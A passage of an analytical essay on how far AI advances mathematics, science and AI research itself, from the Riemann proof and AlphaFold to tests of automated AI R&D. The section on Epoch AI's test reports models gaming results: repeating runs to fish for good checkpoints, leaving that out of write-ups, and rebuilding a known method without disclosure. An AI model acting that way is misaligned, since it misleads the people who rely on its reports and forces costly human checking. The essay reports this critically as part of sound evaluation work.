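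Selection is less of a worry here than with the earlier results. OpenAI could publish 372 successes out of 4,000 attempts, and those problems may have happened to suit AI. The Riemann hypothesis is only one problem, but people had named it in advance as a test of very advanced AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI's dangers, points out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, a University of Chicago number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), compares Alpöge's achievement to finding the right book in a library that holds every possible book. This comparison can't distinguish exploration from theory building. Lean's rules define in advance everything that counts as a proof, so any mathematics that people can write in Lean, including the theories that humans invented, would also count as a find in a known space. Calegari later agreed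 that his wording unfairly suggested a lack of agency.

A better test is what remains after mathematicians simplify the proof. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary and says the hypothesis "should be easy". If mathematicians eventually find a short proof using standard tools, existing mathematics was more powerful than people thought. If every short version needs the same unfamiliar definition, that definition is a good candidate for a new concept.

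Another test is whether the ideas work elsewhere. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist at the Swiss university EPFL, says a problem's importance eventually depends on the avenues its solution opens. An early sign came on 29 November, when the company Axiom Math extended the Riemann proof's method to the zeta functions of some other number systems, in a proof that takes three published theorems as given. The Riemann proof seems to connect unrelated fields, as Wolf's standard for mathematics requires. Extensions like Axiom Math's will help show whether it also opens up a new area of research.

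None of these results shows that AI can choose a good question. Riemann posed his in 1859, Erdős posed his in 1946, and OpenAI gave its model a list of questions. The proofs also will not raise incomes much soon. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the quasi-Riemann result, because the algorithms it makes more certain already have fast versions that work almost all the time. The proofs matter for growth mainly as evidence of what AI might do in fields with more direct uses.

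### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Thousands of wrong proofs from an AI do little harm if something reliably rejects them. Lean does this with its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

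Near-certain checking matters when most AI proofs are wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 is correct. A checker that accepts every correct proof but also 1 percent of the wrong ones would let through about ten wrong proofs for each correct one, and someone would have to sort through all 11 by hand. With a checker that almost never makes a mistake, a success rate of one in 1,000 is good enough, and developers can use the checker's results to train the next model.

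Checking proofs has also become much faster. Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists. In September, Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math's translation of the classification of finite simple groups, a result so long that no human had fully understood it, revealed 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine.

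Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intend. People could easily check this for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and experts had already vetted it. Checking hundreds of less familiar problems takes more work, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

Mathematics also had a large supply of precise questions that people already considered important, and AI is now using it up quickly. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. Progress would then depend more on finding good questions and useful concepts, and there is no equivalent of Lean for checking those.

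## What AI has contributed outside mathematics

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. If AI suggests that a certain protein causes a disease, biologists have to decide whether the idea is worth paying to test, then test it in a laboratory. The largest study of what working scientists think of AI's ideas is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, by Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues at the University of Chicago.

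### How scientists rated AI's hypotheses

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. An AI model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, some factual background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background and asked for new hypotheses. One puzzle was why people who are jointly liable for a group's loans repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The preprint's hypothesis was that group members watch and pressure each other.

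Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and the results use 25,139 ratings from 5,259 of them. Each scientist received five AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their paper, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. The response rate was only 6 percent, but respondents resembled the other invited scientists in age, output, citations and past use of AI.

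The AI hypotheses got middling scores in every field, with the lowest in social science. Scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI's ideas, although they rated the quality no lower. Reluctance to adopt an idea is therefore weak evidence that the idea is bad. Preferring probable and familiar ideas would also make scientists less willing to adopt the kind of framework-breaking ideas that sceptics say AI can't produce.

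Ordinary chat models tended to give similar answers to the same puzzle. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gave more varied answers, though the study couldn't establish how that variety compares with the variety in people's answers.

The word "negate" in the title refers to null hypotheses, which predict that one thing has no effect on another. People seldom proposed them, and every model proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues blame the published research that models learn from, because scientists tend not to publish failed experiments. But the design of the test may explain part of the gap. A question about why group borrowers repay more reliably assumes that they do, so answers are more likely to explain the difference than deny it. The human authors had also seen their results by the time they wrote their papers, while the models had no results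 to see.

The team also analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share that reported at least one null finding had been rising for years but fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing fits the idea that AI discourages null findings, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

Bao and colleagues conclude that AI helps scientists search more widely for ideas, but that people still have to frame the questions and recognise which results would matter. The ratings alone don't establish this. Scientists didn't rate human hypotheses on the same scales, so AI's middling scores can't show that people would have done better. Nobody tested the hypotheses either, so "probable" means only that an expert found a hypothesis believable.

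All 26 models also date from 2025 or earlier. They include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 but none of the systems behind the mathematical results of 2026. The difference between chat and reasoning models shows how much the results depend on the kind of model, so the study can't establish what current models lack. The newer systems' progress in mathematics doesn't prove that they propose better experiments in biology, either. Someone would have to repeat the survey with those systems to find out.

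### AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a longer record because it came out in 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding a shape by experiment can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, the 200 million structures in AlphaFold's free database would have cost $20 trillion, but biology has changed much less than that figure might suggest.

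Hill and Stein compared two groups among 570,000 well-documented proteins. Experiments had already revealed the structures of about 8 percent, so AlphaFold added little new information about those, but it supplied a great deal about the other 92 percent at once. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) summarises their finding that, after the release, the number of papers on proteins without known structures rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the number on those with known structures, and by more than 35 percent by 2024. Because the increase is relative, it shows that biologists turned to less familiar proteins, but not that they did more research in total.

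The number of structures that laboratories solved by experiment hardly changed. Many experimenters now use AlphaFold's prediction as a first draft when they convert X-ray measurements into a structure, whereas previously they needed the known structure of a similar protein. Among proteins with no similar known structure, the use of a first draft rose by 21 percentage points, and by the end of 2024 more than half of these structures started from an AlphaFold prediction. Hill and Stein caution that experiments may also have continued because specialists prefer the work they trained for or don't yet trust the predictions. So the steady number of experiments doesn't prove that biology still needs all of them.

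Early drug research showed no similar shift. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, scientists did not noticeably increase their tests of possible drugs on the newly predicted proteins. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Hill and Stein's explanation is that knowing a protein's shape is not enough, since biologists first have to learn what the protein does in a disease, and AlphaFold did not remove that bottleneck.

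*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found larger effects among AlphaFold's users. It reports that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49 percent higher rate than a baseline of other structural biology, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Patents were 23 to 34 percent more likely to cite their work, similar to the effect of other leading advances in the field. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods.

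AlphaFold users solved many more structures than non-users, yet the total did not rise. A study by Yu, cited by Hill and Stein, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for such differences, but a comparison of users with non-users can rarely remove them all.

Language models may help with the next bottleneck, connecting genes and proteins to diseases. Noah Smith quotes OpenAI's account of a project that used thousands of AI agents to study how disrupting genes affects the mouse brain, based on an existing dataset. Each agent took one gene, searched the literature and proposed explanations. The team estimated that the same analysis would have taken people months to a year. The agents reproduced some human findings and added new leads, which scientists still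 have to test by experiment.

### An AI-designed drug reaches its last trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator of the drug's trial, says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. If so, the AI made a new connection between a known protein and a known disease, a recombination that may be medically useful.

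*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. However, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18-month figure comes from the drug's developer.

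| Step | What it involved | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | About 18 months of AI predictions and laboratory tests | AI shortened this step |
| Phase 1 | Safety tests in 78 healthy people | How the body reacts to the drug |
| Phase 2a | 12 weeks of treatment in 71 patients | Enrolling and observing patients |
| Phase 3, from September 2026 | 52 weeks of treatment in 320 patients | The speed of the disease |
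| From the start of Phase 3 to approval | Three to four years, if all goes well | Enrolment, treatment, analysis and review |

The last trial and the approval process alone will take about as long as the maximum time AI could have saved. Xu estimates that patients will not get the drug outside trials before late 2029 or 2030. Faster computers can't shorten the year of follow-up that the trial needs. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the trial, at 47 centres in China, mainly measures how much lung capacity patients lose in a year.

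The early results are promising but come from only 71 patients. In Phase 2a, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers divided the patients equally among three dosing schedules and the placebo. Each group therefore had only about 18 people, and Phase 3 could still show no benefit.

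Even if one AI-designed drug succeeds, that won't show whether AI has raised the share of drugs that work. Raising that share could speed up medicine much more than designing each drug faster, because companies spend most of their time and money on trials, including trials of drugs that fail. To find out whether it has risen, researchers would need to compare many AI-designed drugs with similar conventional ones through to the end of their trials.

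### Physicists can calculate faster

Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics, and AI has changed it faster. Kagan-Kans interviewed six physicists and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the article on their views of AI. One of the physicists, Suvrat Raju, had built the test of unpublished problems, and an OpenAI model got 49 out of 50 right. For the test, Raju and a colleague had asked other physicists for small, real findings that would take a leading expert about a day to work out.

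In September, leading models solved about 60 percent of these problems. Soon after, GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 percent. The team then showed it the official solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong. The model found subtle errors in the solutions, and its score rose to 98 percent. Each correct answer took one human prompt and less than $3 of computing. Raju doesn't plan a second version, because his colleagues have already contributed the hardest well-defined calculations they could.

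How much this speeds up research depends on how much of a physicist's work is calculation. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas keeps AI agents running around the clock and has Astra check one of his old papers each day. It finds something to comment on in nearly every one. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted up to 20 sessions on his computer, with 10 to 20 agents in each. But Daniel Harlow of MIT says most of his work is deciding what to do, and he is about 95 percent done by the time he has something to calculate. Even instant calculation would therefore shorten his projects by only about 5 percent.

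AI can also suggest a method. Sky News Arabia reports that a model gave the physicist Nathaniel Craig another way to handle quantities that become infinite in some calculations about particles. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, says AI helps with calculations that used to be too long to attempt, which could change what questions physicists pursue. Some enthusiasts have ties to AI companies. OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription, for example, and Anthropic gives Schwartz free computing. But Raju's test supports their claims about calculation.

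From January to October 2026, physicists posted about 30 percent more papers on high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 percent. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but probably sound. Nobody has time to read them all, though, so the increase doesn't show how much more physicists understand. They also still need experiments or observations to test their calculations.

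### Making a material that exists only on a computer

AI has also produced huge libraries of materials that should be stable in theory. Working out how to make a single one can take chemists weeks or months of trials. Technology Networks' *AI Model Guides Scientists Through the Synthesis of Complex Materials* describes an attempt to shorten this step for zeolites, porous crystals useful as catalysts and filters.

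Researchers at MIT took more than 23,000 recipes from 50 years of scientific papers, added random noise to them, and trained a model called DiffSyn to remove it. Given the structure of a desired zeolite, DiffSyn can start from noise and turn it into a plausible recipe, with temperatures, reaction times and proportions of ingredients. The researchers followed its suggestions and made a new zeolite that tolerates heat better. This is experimental evidence that AI can help work out how to make a material, which is slow, as well as propose candidates. But it is only one material from a well-documented family, and DiffSyn was searching a range of recipes that earlier chemists had already explored.

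Candidate materials are harder to turn into samples when fewer recipes exist. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models from 2026 searched for new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers need for stacking chips. The models averaged between 1.3 and 4 materials per run that were suitable according to calculations. Only one candidate from all seven models had a plausible recipe, and the company is still trying to make such materials in its laboratory.

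#### A study that nobody should rely on

Until May 2025, the most striking evidence on AI in research came from a materials laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a November 2024 paper, described the introduction of an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations.

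MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, conducted an internal review and said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) also includes a statement by Daron Acemoglu and fellow economist David Autor, both thanked in the paper, that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. If the data can't be trusted, the paper isn't even weak evidence for a smaller effect.

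The MIT paper's figure may still be circulating. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, January 2026) says that researchers with AI discover 44 percent more materials. The article credits a research-intelligence company and doesn't mention the MIT paper, so the match could be a coincidence, but the figure warrants caution wherever it appears without independent data.

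### What it costs to check an idea

Mathematicians can afford a very high failure rate because a computer rejects wrong proofs cheaply. The table shows how different the position is elsewhere.

| Idea | How people check it | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Translate it into Lean and run the checker | 30 hours for AI to translate Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Theoretical physics paper drafted by AI | Experts go through the calculations | Weeks |
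| Protein structure | X-ray or electron microscope experiments | Months to years, $100,000 or more |
| New material | Make a sample and measure it | Often weeks or months |
| Drug for lung fibrosis | Treat patients and compare them with a placebo group | Three to four years for the last trial and approval |

If one AI idea in 1,000 is right, finding it costs about $1,000 when each check costs $1, and about $100 million when each check costs $100,000. Raising the success rate to one in ten would cut the $100 million to $1 million. In laboratory sciences, where checks can be expensive, AI therefore helps much more by picking better ideas than by producing more of them.

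AI isn't yet very good at picking the best hypotheses, at least in the study by Bao and colleagues. Three AI models rated the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists, and the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, letting such a model choose the best of ten ideas brings only about a third of the improvement over a random pick that the scientist's own choice would bring.

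The team then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology and social science, it picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher in 62 to 69 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a roughly similar comparison, peer reviewers of conference papers agree about 61 percent of the time, so people aren't reliable judges either. A model trained on opinions may also learn scientists' preference for ideas like their own. Lean doesn't have this bias because its results don't depend on what anyone finds plausible.

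Robots can make some experimental checks much faster. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that an automated laboratory called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make tiny light-emitting crystals brighter. Each reaction took place in a droplet, and the system used every measurement to choose the next recipe. Scientists had set the goal and the ingredients in advance. The method suits reactions that are small, quick and easy to measure. In such fields, AI could work almost as it does in mathematics, but researchers cannot use droplets to study how lung disease progresses over a year.

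### No measured gain in productivity yet

No one has yet traced a rise in total factor productivity to AI-assisted research. Even Noah Smith, who expects a golden age of science, wrote in October 2026 that it was "far too early to tell" how much AI will speed up productivity growth. Hill and Stein reviewed the evidence that spring and found little on how AI changes research in practice, let alone on what it adds to the economy.

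The lack of a measured gain is weak evidence of how large the effect will be. US total factor productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, and Epoch AI attributes about half of such growth to research. If AI had already made all research 10 percent faster, that would add only about 0.03 percentage points to annual growth. The official figures vary by much more than that from year to year. The gain would also be delayed, because companies have to turn discoveries into products and customers have to adopt them.

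If productivity growth picks up soon, the cause is more likely to be AI that helps people with ordinary office work than AI that makes discoveries. The effects of AI discoveries should appear first in data closer to the laboratory, such as a rise in drug tests on the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold revealed, or a higher success rate in clinical trials.

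## Whether better AI itself needs new ideas

If current AI cannot produce the ideas that matter, researchers may still invent a kind that can. Some of them think this will take an invention as important as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models have used since. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and learns which words are relevant to which others. Earlier networks processed one word at a time, which made them slow to train and likely to lose information from earlier in a long passage. If progress will stall without another invention that important, when transformative AI arrives will depend on when a person or an AI system comes up with it.

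### What four sceptics say is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta, left the company in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models. He thinks they don't understand the physical world, have no lasting memory and can't plan. His alternative learns largely from video and predicts an abstract summary of what happens next. It might learn that a glass pushed off a table will probably break, without trying to predict where each piece will land.

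Richard Sutton's main complaint is that language models stop learning when their training ends, whereas people and animals keep learning from the results of their actions. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton counts language models partly among the methods built on human knowledge, because they start from what people have written.

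Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, said in a November 2025 interview that the "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to research. He argued that models generalise far worse than people, noting that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, and he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person.

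François Chollet, a former Google engineer, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so he gives little credit for skills that took enormous amounts of training data. He favours combining neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. Unlike the other three, he has built a series of public tests of the ability he thinks is missing. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games whose patterns the player has to work out. People score above 90 percent, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The other scores come from that article, from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

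| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official setup | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, official setup | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own setup | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

Language models went from almost zero to a nearly perfect score in about five months of 2026. Part of the original difficulty came from the official setup rather than a lack of intelligence. The setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and the same model scored five times as high when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise what had happened earlier.

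Chollet's more lasting criterion, set in 2024, is that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Solving one test does not meet that criterion. But models have now solved all three versions of his test without the design change he recommended, which weakens the case that such a change is necessary. LeCun's and Sutskever's claims are harder to check because neither comes with such a test.

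### The case for continuing

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the debate is over. In April 2026 he told Big Technology (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that text models are "going to go to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI had just dropped video generation to concentrate on text models, which gave him a strong reason to defend them.

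Better support comes from Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who don't sell AI models. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5 to 25 percent within a year, largely without bigger training runs. They credit training by trial and error, and conclude that more such techniques probably remain to be discovered. If so, progress does need new ideas, but they can be improvements to current kinds of systems.

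The transformer was also less of a break from earlier work than people often assume. Its central mechanism, attention, dates from 2014, when researchers added it to older networks to improve translation. The 2017 design kept attention, combined it with other known parts, and dropped the part that read words in order. In Margaret Boden's terms, this was mostly a recombination, with one old assumption removed. Being "comparable to the transformer" is therefore a much lower standard than being comparable to relativity.

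### How much came from ideas and how much from computing power

The best way to separate the two is to ask how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then described each model with a simple equation:

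capability = k · log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing power needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

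Judging by the same figures, ideas account for slightly more than half of the improvement in the leading models. Their capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to training runs that grow about 4.5-fold a year.

These estimates are very uncertain because k rests on three families of models. One family implies a fourfold gain in efficiency each year and another a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The share of progress due to ideas could then be anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

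A sceptic can take the central estimate, a sixfold gain each year, as evidence that scale alone was never enough. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments that support this reading. They attributed most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 to a single change, the move to the transformer. If large gains come from a few rare inventions, progress could slow once companies have exhausted the latest one.

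Optimists can cite the same sixfold yearly gain as evidence that useful ideas keep arriving without anyone abandoning language models. At that rate, an invention that cut the computing power needed by a factor of 60 would equal only about 2.3 years of ordinary progress.

The data can't settle the question, partly because ideas and computing power depend on each other. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run, so the idea helped much more in 2023 than it would have on the computers of 2012. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method helps equally at every size, and acknowledge that they lack the data to test this. Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. More fundamentally, efficiency estimates measure how much less computing power is needed for abilities that models already have. If Sutskever is right that models lack a human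 ability to learn from little practice, we couldn't tell from years of sixfold gains whether they were getting any closer to it.

### Asking AI to invent a training method

Even if the sceptics are right that an invention is needed, they could be wrong about the delay if AI can help to make it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by Epoch AI. The group picked a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, with no internet access, to find a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

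On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared results after similar training time. Sol seems to have achieved even that gain by copying techniques it already had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up. A person therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time AI research is supposed to save.

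Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, came closer but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. These models had the idea but could not make it work as well as its inventors had, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

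The test covers one invention in one area. It also sets a high standard, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with the same task and budget would probably not have matched it either. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's models could do, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

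### Answering a question that another team has already answered

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the broader job of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. They asked the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for its own running costs, and extra computing for experiments.

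The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

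The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. In the persona study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. They then asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

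In a repeat of the second study, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that it used up the whole budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the particular model or the software around it caused the failures.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The judges knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and have published the reviews and records so that others can check their interpretation. A bigger uncertainty is whether AI progress depends on answering open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from improving measurable scores, which agents already do very well, their failure to write a conference paper may matter little.

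### Half of the short tasks at OpenAI

Data from inside the companies show more progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

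Suppose a project consists of five tasks of two to four hours, and each must succeed before the next can start. An agent with a 23 percent chance of completing each task would finish the project unaided about once in 1,600 attempts, and one with a 46 percent chance would finish it about once in 49. Doubling the success rate on single tasks makes the whole project 32 times as likely to succeed. This is a reason to expect unaided research to improve suddenly after years of looking hopeless. Real agents can retry a failed step, so their odds would be better than this in both cases.

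The trend may be misleading because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may have changed their choices as the models improved. A success rate near 50 percent is also less useful when someone has to find the failures. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

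OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the researchers who ran the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas.

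This is anecdotal, and researchers may not remember accurately who thought of what. But it is the most direct evidence that AI has begun to contribute ideas to its own successors. The AI contributed by making suggestions to someone who already knew what they were trying to do.

### Faster progress with people in charge

AI can help researchers find new ideas faster without coming up with any itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, according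 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

That 80 percent is much less certain than the acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speedup. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

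METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised experiment, avoids some of these problems. Participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. AI does best on tasks like this one, where the goal is fixed and easy to measure. Both this experiment and the Anthropic data are consistent with AI making researchers faster at testing ideas, which would raise the rate of discovery even if every idea came from a person.

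### Who chooses the direction

In all of this evidence, people decided what was worth working on. Epoch AI specified the kind of method to look for, and OpenAI's researchers assigned the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions, and although their agents did choose among approaches, they chose badly.

OpenAI's earlier data suggest that researchers seldom let agents choose the direction of research. In September the company sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating results, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning remained rare. This doesn't prove that agents can't do it, since choosing a direction takes up few of a researcher's hours and may be the part of the job people least want to give away. But OpenAI's staff say that agents lack "research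 taste", and one staff member who still trusts human judgement more has no confidence that this advantage will last.

In a direct test, AI and experienced researchers would each propose research directions, and every proposal would get the same computing budget and the same team of agents. Judges who didn't know where a proposal came from would then check whether the resulting methods still helped in much larger models. Success would have to mean more than a higher score on one test, or the AI could succeed by picking safe projects with small gains.

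Most research directions fail, so luck would decide a small trial comparing human and AI proposals. If one in 20 human proposals succeeds and AI proposals succeed twice as often, a company would need to pursue more than 400 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Nobody could afford this at full scale, though agents make the small early experiments much cheaper.

A company could first record how promising AI and its own researchers think each of its planned projects is, then compare both sets of forecasts with the results. This would test how well AI judges other people's ideas, but not whether it can come up with good ones itself. If AI proposed a research direction unprompted, experienced researchers rejected it, and it later improved a released model, that would be evidence that AI can do both. One such case could be luck, but several from a list of proposals recorded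 in advance would be hard to credit to the researchers who rejected them.

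## How AI changes the practice of science

Scientists build careers on their own publications, but economic growth depends on the combined discoveries of all scientists. AI could therefore help every scientist who uses it and still hold back science as a whole, for example if they all study the same questions or write more papers than anyone can check.

### More papers on fewer topics

The largest study of this conflict is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in Nature in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model called BERT to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 against a sample labelled by experts, on a measure that penalises both missed papers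 and false alarms. It flagged about 311,000 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

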